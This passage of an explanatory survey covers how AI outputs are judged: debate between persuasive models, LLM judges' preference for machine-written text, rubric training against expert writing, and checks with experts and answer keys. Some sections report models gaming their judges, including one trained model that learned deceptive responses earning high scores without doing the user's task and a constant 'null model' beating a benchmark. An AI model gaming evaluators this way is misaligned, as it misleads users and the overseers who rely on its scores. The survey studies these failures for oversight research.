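Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to ignore an adviser that keeps misleading them. In the third experiment, an adviser argued for either four correct or four wrong answers, then tried to talk the participant out of a correct answer held with 95% confidence. When participants had seen the right answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser succeeded 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. A judge who never learns the right answer may therefore keep rewarding a persuasive model that is always wrong.

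The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. In the last conversation, GPT-5 won 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, while people won 65% and 33%. The gap between true and false answers was 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 for people. In this sample, a win by GPT-5 was therefore weaker evidence that the answer was true, though the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant.

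### Debate between persuasive models

In all these experiments, the judge hears from only one persuader. Adding an opponent can change the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave models QuALITY stories that the judges could not see. In one format, a single adviser argued for an answer that was correct half the time. In the other, two models argued for opposite answers. Software marked the quotations that came from the story.

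| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example through best-of-n sampling with a preference model that could not see the story. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because it helped advisers with wrong answers more than those with right ones. These trends come from tests with language models as judges, while the human trial compared the formats using strong debaters.

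A simple model explains how both can happen. Let u be a model's general power to persuade, in log-odds, and v the extra power it has when arguing for the truth. A lone adviser pushes the judge by u + v towards a true answer or by u − v towards a false one. When two copies of the model debate, the judge favours the true answer with log-odds

(u + v) − (u − v) = 2v.

General persuasiveness (u) cancels out, and only the advantage of truth (v) remains. Judges become more accurate if v grows along with u, as it did in Khan and colleagues' debates. They measured v almost directly by rating each model separately on arguing the correct side and the incorrect side. The difference between the two ratings was larger for more persuasive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs.

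Verified quotations were probably important to this success. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. The debaters differed from the judges mainly because they had read the text, whereas future models may be able to reason in ways that judges cannot follow.

Other tests of debate with human judges have been encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9% more accurate about COVID-19 claims, while a single adviser made them 1.3% less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but weaker models acting as judges improved in some settings and got worse in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges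 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, although every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

An ordinary comparison with a human reference also shows the judge two texts, but it lacks the features that make debate work, because neither text replies to the other and the two writers are not equally persuasive. If the model's u is larger than the person's, the difference does not cancel out and raises the model's win rate. On questions with known answers, evaluators can estimate this difference by having the model and the person each argue for both the true and the false answer. If the model wins by the same margin in log-odds whichever side it takes, that margin is due to persuasion alone.

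## Language-model judges that rank models above expert writers

An LLM judge can read an entire research paper before each comparison, which few paid human judges have time to do. This makes it useful for judging long or technical texts, if it can recognise good writing. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested whether it can in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They took well-written computer science papers and removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from each. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. An LLM judge then chose between the replacement and the original.

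GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judge preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Each judge saw every pair of sections in both orders, and a section won only if the judge chose it both times. The team used a set of 52 sections from 13 papers, and the percentages match 33 and 44 wins out of 52. With 52 comparisons, the lower figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

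The team also tried rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A model wrote a rubric for each missing section, and a judge scored both versions against it. The model-written section scored higher every time.

### Rubrics that reward a "mini-paper"

Each rubric had four to six criteria. The judge gave a score sᵢ from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the criterion's weight was wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The total was

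score = L × Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where L is a length factor. It equals 1 for sections between 88% and 115% of the target length and falls to 0 over a further 20%. Without a length limit, models tended to write up to three times as much as the human authors and score higher for it.

Under the standard instructions, the rubric writer had to name the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey, which produced a checklist covering the whole paper. A section could score well by restating a little of everything, becoming what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper". Human authors lost points for the many details they leave out of a section because those details appear elsewhere in the paper.

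Suppose a judge scores conclusions on five equally weighted criteria, which cover the problem, the method, the data, the main result and the limitations. A human's conclusion discusses only the problem and the main result, scoring 9 on each and 2 on the other three criteria, for an average of 4.8. A model's conclusion covers all five topics adequately, scores 7 on each and wins with an average of 7.0. If readers want a conclusion to be selective, the model has won by exploiting the judge.

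The checklist explains less about the direct comparisons, where the judges had no rubric and still preferred the models.

### Preference for machine-written text

Other experiments suggest that LLM judges favour machine-written text more generally. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between pairs of products, research papers or films. Both options in a pair were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written the descriptions. The table shows how often each group chose the option with the machine-written description.

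| Item | GPT-4 text: LLM judges | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: LLM judges | GPT-3.5 text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on what real differences in quality could explain, and count the excess as bias. But people may have noticed the same differences as the models and made more random errors. LLM judges chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 78% of the time and its film summaries 70% of the time, while people chose them 61% and 58% of the time. The human rates are what we would expect if people shared the LLM judges' preferences but made the opposite choice at random 30% of the time.

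Random error only pulls results towards 50%, so it cannot explain the result for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the models preferred the machine-written ones. This is the study's best evidence of bias, though it comes from about six raters and older models. Raters could also state no preference, and if the 36% counts those answers against the machine-written descriptions, the reversal is weaker than it looks.

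Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a similar split with newer models. They compared 100 short stories by Reddit users with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters who did not know the source rated the two groups about equally creative, with average scores of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine-written ones. An LLM judge scored the machine-written stories higher on all 11 dimensions and gave every one of them full marks on six, including originality and value.

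At least four of the five writers were different models from the judge, so the judge was not just favouring its own work. Its scores also did not predict well which human stories people liked. Its scores for how surprising those stories were had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the human scores.

It is unclear why LLM judges favour LLM-written text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers favoured LLM-written research papers, which were shorter than the human-written ones but had a more varied vocabulary and longer words. A simple preference for length would have favoured the human-written papers.

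### Self-preference

Judges may also favour their own writing. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing a judge's own poor answer with an equally poor one from another model. They attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty on hard questions. The remaining 10.4% is unevenly spread. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the largest Qwen2.5 model favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to favour its own weaker summary than another model's. Earlier tests had therefore often identified the wrong models as the most biased.

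This work provides little evidence on whether judges favour machine-written text over human text, because the control compares one model's answer with another's. A general bias toward machine prose would affect both answers and cancel out. A judge with no self-preference could therefore still rank every model above an expert.

### Learning rubrics from expert writing

Li and colleagues tried to correct the judge by using expert writing as the standard. Their method, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), assumes that the expert's text is better than the model's. A good rubric should therefore produce a large positive value of

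gap = average score of human texts − average score of model texts.

The method repeats three steps:

1. Search for rubric-writing instructions that make the gap as large as possible for the current model.
2. Train the model to score well on the resulting rubrics.
3. Return to the first step with the trained model, and stop when the search can no longer find a gap.

This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce convincing examples while another learns to tell them from real ones.

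In the first test of the search, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections, generated the rubrics and did the scoring. Another model, Kimi K2.6, revised the instructions seven times. Before each revision it saw the current instructions, the scores and the judge's short explanations, with the worst failures first. It did not see the papers or the competing sections. The researchers told it to widen the gap by rewarding real quality and to avoid superficial signs of authorship.

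On five papers held out from the search, the gap started at −4.2, turned positive at the fourth revision and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. The average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, still only half marks, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. These final scores differ by only 2.3, so they may come from a revision after the peak. About three quarters of the change in the gap came from scoring the model lower.

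The best instructions gave 35% to 40% of the weight to "scope discipline", meaning leaving out material that belongs in another section. One small misplaced detail capped a section's score on that criterion at 5 out of 10. The instructions also required abstracts to describe gains broadly and omit exact numerical results.

### Training on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on sections from 561 papers. They ran two rounds of training and learned a third set of rubrics that they used only for testing. They also ran one round on each of two other tasks. In one, the model wrote the next passage of a novel, about 300 words long. The test novels were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. In the other, it wrote sections of Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured".

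A larger Qwen model was the judge during training, and GPT-5.6 scored the final results. The table scales scores so that the human text gets 10. For papers, it gives each model's lowest score across the three sets of rubrics.

| Writer | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
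| Best other model | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The trained model came first among the models on papers and stories but stayed far behind on Wikipedia. Its lead on papers is less impressive because it had trained on two of the three sets of rubrics. On the third set, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.6.

The separate scores for each set of paper rubrics also show the model exploiting its judge along the way:

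| Stage of training | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After round one | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After round two | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the first set of rubrics raised the model's score above the human score on that set but did not improve its score on the third set. Its score on the second set fell by one-third. Some drop was likely, because the second set came from a search for rubrics that would expose this model's remaining faults. After training on the first and second sets, the model also improved on the third, which is the best evidence from the rubrics that it had learned something general.

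The story rubric scores did not reflect a large change in style. The novelists' sentences averaged 17 words, and the untrained model's averaged 13. After RL-XAR training, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, further from the novelists' average than before training. When the researchers added a second reward for matching the human text on measurable features such as sentence length and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this reward.

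The researchers also judged two small blind tests themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained Qwen3.5-27B by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers, and by 19 to 1 on stories. Luck is very unlikely to explain either result. But the researchers had designed the training and may have shared the taste it rewarded. They also compared only two versions of a model, so the results cannot show how the trained version compares with a human writer.

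The results depended on the strength of the judge as well as on the rubrics. In a separate comparison using learned rubrics, the judge Qwen3.5-27B scored Muse Spark's stories 0.55 points above the novelists' on average, and its Wikipedia sections 0.39 points above the originals. GPT-5.6 scored the novelists' stories more than 4.5 points above Muse Spark's. On papers, all four judges tested scored the human text higher. Li and colleagues conclude that a weak judge cannot detect the gap, and they attribute the small gain on Wikipedia partly to the training judge.

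The search for rubrics also needs a capable model. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found instructions that favoured the human paper sections, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to. A developer with a weak search model might find no gap and stop too early, even though a stronger model could still find one.

### Is the human text better?

The method assumes that the expert's text is better. If that is false, the search can still find a rubric that separates human writing from model writing, but the rubric may reward habits unrelated to quality. Training would then teach the model to copy those habits. The learned instructions for papers require the rubric to separate excellent human writing from competent model writing, so a high human score on such a rubric cannot confirm that the human writing is better.

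The assumption has more independent support for stories and Wikipedia, where prize committees and human editors had recognised the work. Even there, a novelist's prize does not show that every 300-word passage is better than a model's version. The story task also requires the writer to match the author's established voice and style, which gives the author's own continuation an advantage.

For papers, the evidence of quality came from a model, Muse Spark 1.1, which rated the writing in 400 of them. The researchers used the top 13 to learn and test the rubrics, then checked whether the rubrics favoured the human sections more strongly in better-written papers. The human sections led GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in high-quality papers, 0.95 in medium-quality papers and 0.37 in low-quality papers.

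This pattern supports the method, because a rubric that only detected human authorship should give people about the same lead at every level of quality. But the quality ratings seem to have come from Muse Spark as well, and they covered qualities that the rubrics also reward, such as conciseness. The check therefore shows agreement between two model-based measures of quality. Human authors also kept a small lead in the low-quality papers, perhaps because GPT-5.6 wrote even worse sections or because the rubric gives some credit for human habits.

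In another comparison, the gap grew without any change in the quality of the texts. It rose from 1.79 to 2.49 on held-out papers, with GPT-5.6 as judge, when the rubric writer could read the human section before writing the rubric. The researchers expected this, since such rubrics can reward whatever the human happened to write. Their main method hides the human section from the rubric writer, but it still searches for instructions that produce rubrics favouring that section.

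The second set of paper rubrics challenges the assumption more directly, because eight of the ten models tested outscored the human authors on it, with GPT-5.6 highest at 11.5. It seems more likely that these rubrics measure quality poorly than that most current models write better paper sections than the experts, because the search had fitted the rubrics to one particular model's faults. If so, a rubric can score experts above the model whose faults it targets and still misjudge other models.

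Human readers also sometimes prefer LLM-edited text to the human original. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that raters tended to prefer LLM-revised scientific text, especially for clarity and excitement, though they chose the original in a substantial share of cases. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred an LLM-edited abstract, while 27% to 28% preferred each of the alternatives, a human-written abstract and a fully machine-written one. One experimental condition accounted for most of the edited abstracts' lead.

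These studies do not contradict the assumption about expert writing, because they did not select their human texts in the same way, but they do cast doubt on some of the learned criteria. Readers in *LLM or Human?* criticised human-written abstracts for lacking numbers, whereas the learned instructions penalise abstracts for including exact results. The best test would be to have outside experts choose blindly between the original sections and the trained model's versions.

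### High scores from deceptive outputs

Li and colleagues used a different judge for the final scoring than for training, but a model can learn to produce outputs that both judges score too highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example of this. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiment, with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples of its scoring.

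Some of these smaller judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others, which had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, reasoned first. On a fixed test, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge with 8 billion scored 89.3. The two kinds of judge differed much more when used for training. Models trained with direct judges eventually received near-perfect scores from those judges while their gold scores fell. A KL penalty did not prevent this, and larger judges only delayed it.

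With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to earn high scores with deceptive responses that did not do what users had asked. From the scores alone, the faster gains could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough in quality.

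The same model then did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

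In an earlier and more extreme result, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt, could achieve a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the damage showed up as a falling gold score. Here the gold judge shared the weakness, so the problem didn't show up in its score, or in a public benchmark that used another judge. People had to read the outputs to find it. This makes the RL-XAR team's small blind tests more valuable, because people read the trained model's outputs and would probably have noticed if it had stopped doing the task.

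### Judges that lose their validity

A judge can also become unreliable without any deception. Dietz describes in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) how this can happen with systems that search for documents and use them to write answers. Researchers first validate an LLM judge by checking that it ranks existing systems much as people do. Developers then build a similar judge into new systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. This often improves the systems by human standards.

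The earlier validation is also out of date because it used older systems that did not produce what the judge looks for. The new systems do, so their scores partly measure how closely they follow the judge. Dietz compares the problem to defining "relevant documents" as the top 20 results from BM25, a standard search formula, and then using that definition to evaluate BM25. BM25 would get a perfect score even though its search results are imperfect.

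Suppose a judge counts how many of ten expected facts an answer contains. Older systems include between two and eight, and better systems include more, so the judge ranks them much as people would. Developers then build the same check into their systems, and every answer contains all ten facts. The judge now gives every answer the same score, even if some are clear and others are confusing or add false claims.

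Dietz argues from earlier findings rather than a new experiment, but RL-XAR provides an example. On the first paper rubrics, the untrained model scored below the human authors. After one round of training, it scored above them on the same rubrics, but the second rubrics showed that it still had serious faults.

Common safeguards include combining several judges, varying their prompts and hiding the labels. Dietz points out that these are ineffective because developers can build them all into their systems too, but cannot build in human judgement in the same way. Dietz therefore calls for fresh human judgements of current systems in every evaluation cycle. RL-XAR updates its rubrics in each round, but always on the assumption that the human text is better, so it would need new human comparisons to meet this standard.

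## Checking a win with experts, answer keys and later outcomes

New human judgements help only if the people giving them can recognise good work. Evaluators can check a win with a better-informed judge, a known answer, and the results of acting on the output. The win should survive these checks if it reflects better work, and shrink or turn into a loss if it comes from exploiting the judge.

If a model's work really is better, judges who make fewer random errors can raise its win rate. For example, if a model is better in 70% of pairs, cutting the judges' error rate from 20% to 5% raises its win rate from 62% to 68%. A win rate that falls when more reliable experts replace the earlier judges therefore suggests that either the earlier judges were biased towards the model or the experts are biased against it.

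### Expert and general readers of fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and general readers. They paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. The 50 authors they imitated included Nobel laureates and Booker Prize winners. Writers and models received the same 20 samples of the author's work, description of the style and outline of the passage's content.

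The MFA writers were also the expert readers, though they never judged their own passages. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing. Readers in both groups compared a human passage with an AI passage, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they saw the author's original passage and chose the version closer to its style.

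In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked only from the prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They left out the original passages used in the test.

The researchers report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two choices, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 5.42, for example, means odds of 2.33 to 1, or a win rate of 70%. The table gives win rates for the AI passages. Those for the prompted models are converted from the odds ratios in this way, and those for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' estimates.

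| AI version | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 80% | 70% |

General readers thought passages from prompted models were slightly better written than the human ones, but experts chose the human passage nearly three times out of four. After the models were fine-tuned, experts also preferred the AI passages. They chose them for writing quality 58% of the time, with an uncertainty interval of about 52% to 63%, so the lead is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

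The experts also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and general readers never scored above 0.26. Low agreement pulls a win rate towards 50%, so it cannot explain why general readers favoured the fine-tuned models more strongly than experts did. General readers seem to have liked something in the AI passages that experts valued less.

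The experts' choices may have reflected loyalty as well as better judgement. They had a professional interest in human writing, and fellow MFA writers had written the human passages. Nobody told them which passages came from a model, but they may have guessed. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and the more confidently it identified a passage as AI, the less likely experts were to choose it. Clichés and two other measured features of style accounted for about a quarter of this tendency. The rest could reflect unmeasured faults or a dislike of anything that sounded like a chatbot.

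Loyalty is less likely to have influenced the fine-tuned comparison, because Pangram flagged only 3% of those passages as AI-written. If the experts could not spot them either, the comparison was properly blind. Their preference for the AI passages would then be stronger evidence of good writing than their earlier rejection of AI passages was of bad writing.

However, the MFA writers were imitating another person's voice from 20 samples, while the model had trained on everything that person had published. The result does not show that the model would beat the same writers at their own fiction, or that it could sustain a plot beyond 450 words. Even so, it shows that training methods such as expert-aligned rubrics can be wrong to treat the expert's text as better.

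On writing quality, fine-tuned models had a win rate above 50% for 28 of the 30 authors. These results mostly reflect the judgments of general readers, because each pair had 21 general readers and only three experts, and the win rates pool both groups.

### Professional graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the same check to a much wider range of work. It covers 44 occupations in which people work mainly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

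For a public set of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled model and human work, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human version.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals won the other 52.4% outright, so they still had the lead. The 47.6% figure counts a tie as a full success. If 10% of comparisons were ties, counting each as half would lower Claude's score to 42.6%, and a model exactly level with the professionals would win or tie in 55% of comparisons.

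Those results date from October 2025. OpenAI's models had been improving on the test at a roughly steady rate until then, so newer models probably score higher. When they pass 50%, how ties are counted will matter more, because a headline such as "matches or beats professionals in most tasks" can be true of a model that loses more often than it wins.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. These clues could have influenced a grader with strong views about AI. But OpenAI did not obviously favour itself, since a competitor's model came first.

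Presentation had a clear effect. Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work for correctness, look at images of its finished files, and avoid unusual characters and excess words. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files. The share of its PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from fewer mistakes in content, because the prompt covered correctness as well as formatting.

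Graders were right to penalise slides covered in black squares, because a consultant who delivers them has done the job badly, even though a preference for tidy formatting can be a bias in a chatbot arena. Appearance would exploit the judge only if it led graders to miss or forgive errors in substance. That could happen, because graders can notice a broken layout within an hour, but an hour may not be long enough to check seven hours of calculations.

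Even these graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, slightly less often than the trained contractors who compared short summaries of Reddit posts for Stiennon and colleagues. Complex work gives professionals more to disagree about, and some may care more about layout while others focus on figures. OpenAI trained an automatic grader to imitate the graders, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute.

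GDPval also supplies the full context in each prompt. Professionals often have to find out what a client wants, talk to colleagues and use software that an outsider cannot access. The benchmark leaves this out. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when prompts contained less context. A win on GDPval would therefore show that a model can produce a better document from a complete brief, which is only part of most jobs.

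### Diagnoses with a known answer

An answer key largely removes the judge's taste from the comparison. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors with different roles, such as ranking possible diagnoses or looking for evidence against the leading one. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

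*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests through a text chat. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test was irrelevant.

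A third model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a five-point scale that physicians wrote:

- 5: the same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it
- 4: the right disease with a minor omission, so treatment would hardly change
- 3: the right general category with a major error, or a correct diagnosis alongside an unrelated one
- 2: a mostly wrong diagnosis with superficial similarities
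- 1: a completely wrong diagnosis

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Adding an unrelated diagnosis in the hope that one of the two is right lowers the score to 3, so hedging does not help. A confident tone or a long explanation should not help either, because the marker compares only the diagnoses.

The marker is still a language model, so Nori and colleagues had physicians check its marking of 112 diagnoses, half from people and half from the AI system. The physicians disagreed with it on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Errors this rare could not produce a lead of 47 percentage points.

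Memorised answers are a greater concern, because the journal had published all the cases. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. The *Science study* got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). These newer models may have been trained on some of the 56 cases, which would weaken the safeguard unless Microsoft has since added newer cases.

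Most of the ability came from the underlying model. In the earlier research, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of cases with a simple prompt and 81.9% as part of MAI-DxO without a budget limit. The system also cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

The comparison with physicians is less reliable than the scoring. In the 2025 version, the 21 physicians were all generalists, spent an average of 12 minutes on each case and could not look anything up. Their score of 20% is a poor measure of how well doctors handle such cases, since a generalist would normally refer them to a specialist. In the *Science* study, some physicians could use references, which raised their score by 14 points, but there were no specialists or teams. The best achievable human score on hard cases is therefore probably well above 36%.

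The complex cases also include no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that was not there. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. A system that detects it in 83% of them but wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of the other patients would produce about 8 correct diagnoses and 50 false ones. The system kept its lead on the emergency cases, which involve more typical illnesses, and this partly answers the objection. Simulations still cannot show whether patients would recover faster or avoid unnecessary treatment.

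A separate study used real emergency patients' records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The researchers graded the model at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model's lead is much smaller than the one in Microsoft's simulation, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Microsoft plans its own study at the same hospital, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

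### Mistakes in answer keys

Medical cases from a leading journal have unusually reliable answers. Other answer keys contain many mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed six widely used benchmarks. In most of the reviewed cases where a model's answer had been marked wrong, the fault lay in the reference solution, the automatic grader or an ambiguous question. After the physicists corrected or removed the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another.

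These corrected scores come from smaller sets of questions, so the scores before and after correction are not from exactly the same test. A review that looks for unfairly rejected answers will also tend to raise scores. Finding the cases where a model reached the right result by faulty reasoning would require a similar review of accepted answers.

When a model is compared with people, a faulty answer key usually makes the better side's lead look smaller. Suppose one side is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the key is wrong for a fifth of the questions. If wrong answers never match the faulty key, the scores fall to 72% and 48%, and the lead shrinks from 30 points to 24. But the key can exaggerate a model's lead if the model has memorised it, because the model then earns points for mistakes that a careful person would not make.

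A larger limitation is that most work has no answer key. Sous studied only text problems with a final answer that someone can check. Even near-perfect scores on these problems do not show that a model can choose a worthwhile research question, because someone has to do the research to find out whether the question was worthwhile.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University asked 49 natural-language processing researchers to write research proposals. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Expert reviewers who did not know the source rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

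In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had other researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher chose a topic, and the team assigned them an idea at random. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

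| Measure | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI's ideas led by 1.17 points before the experiments and trailed by 0.66 afterwards. Their larger fall is better established than the human ideas' final lead. That lead was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point. It became significant on several measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

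The ideas were assigned at random, so the winner's curse is an unlikely explanation for the fall in scores. It would have made some fall inevitable if the team had picked the ideas with the highest first scores. The reviewers of the proposals had overrated the AI's ideas as a group, at least by the standard of the later reviewers who saw the results.

One reason is that reviewers in the first stage, who were reading proposals, often assumed that the method would work, while those in the second stage could see whether it had. The second-stage reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experimental design, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

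The AI also tended to promise more ambitious experiments. One of its proposals would have had native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas but no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. The AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded these six, so this kind of overpromising explains only a small part of the difference.

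The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the system generated 4,000 initial ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This resembles best-of-n sampling with a very large n and a judge that could not test the ideas. If the same superficial features impressed both that judge and the human reviewers, selection would have favoured ideas that looked better than they were. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require carrying out some of the ideas the tournament rejected.

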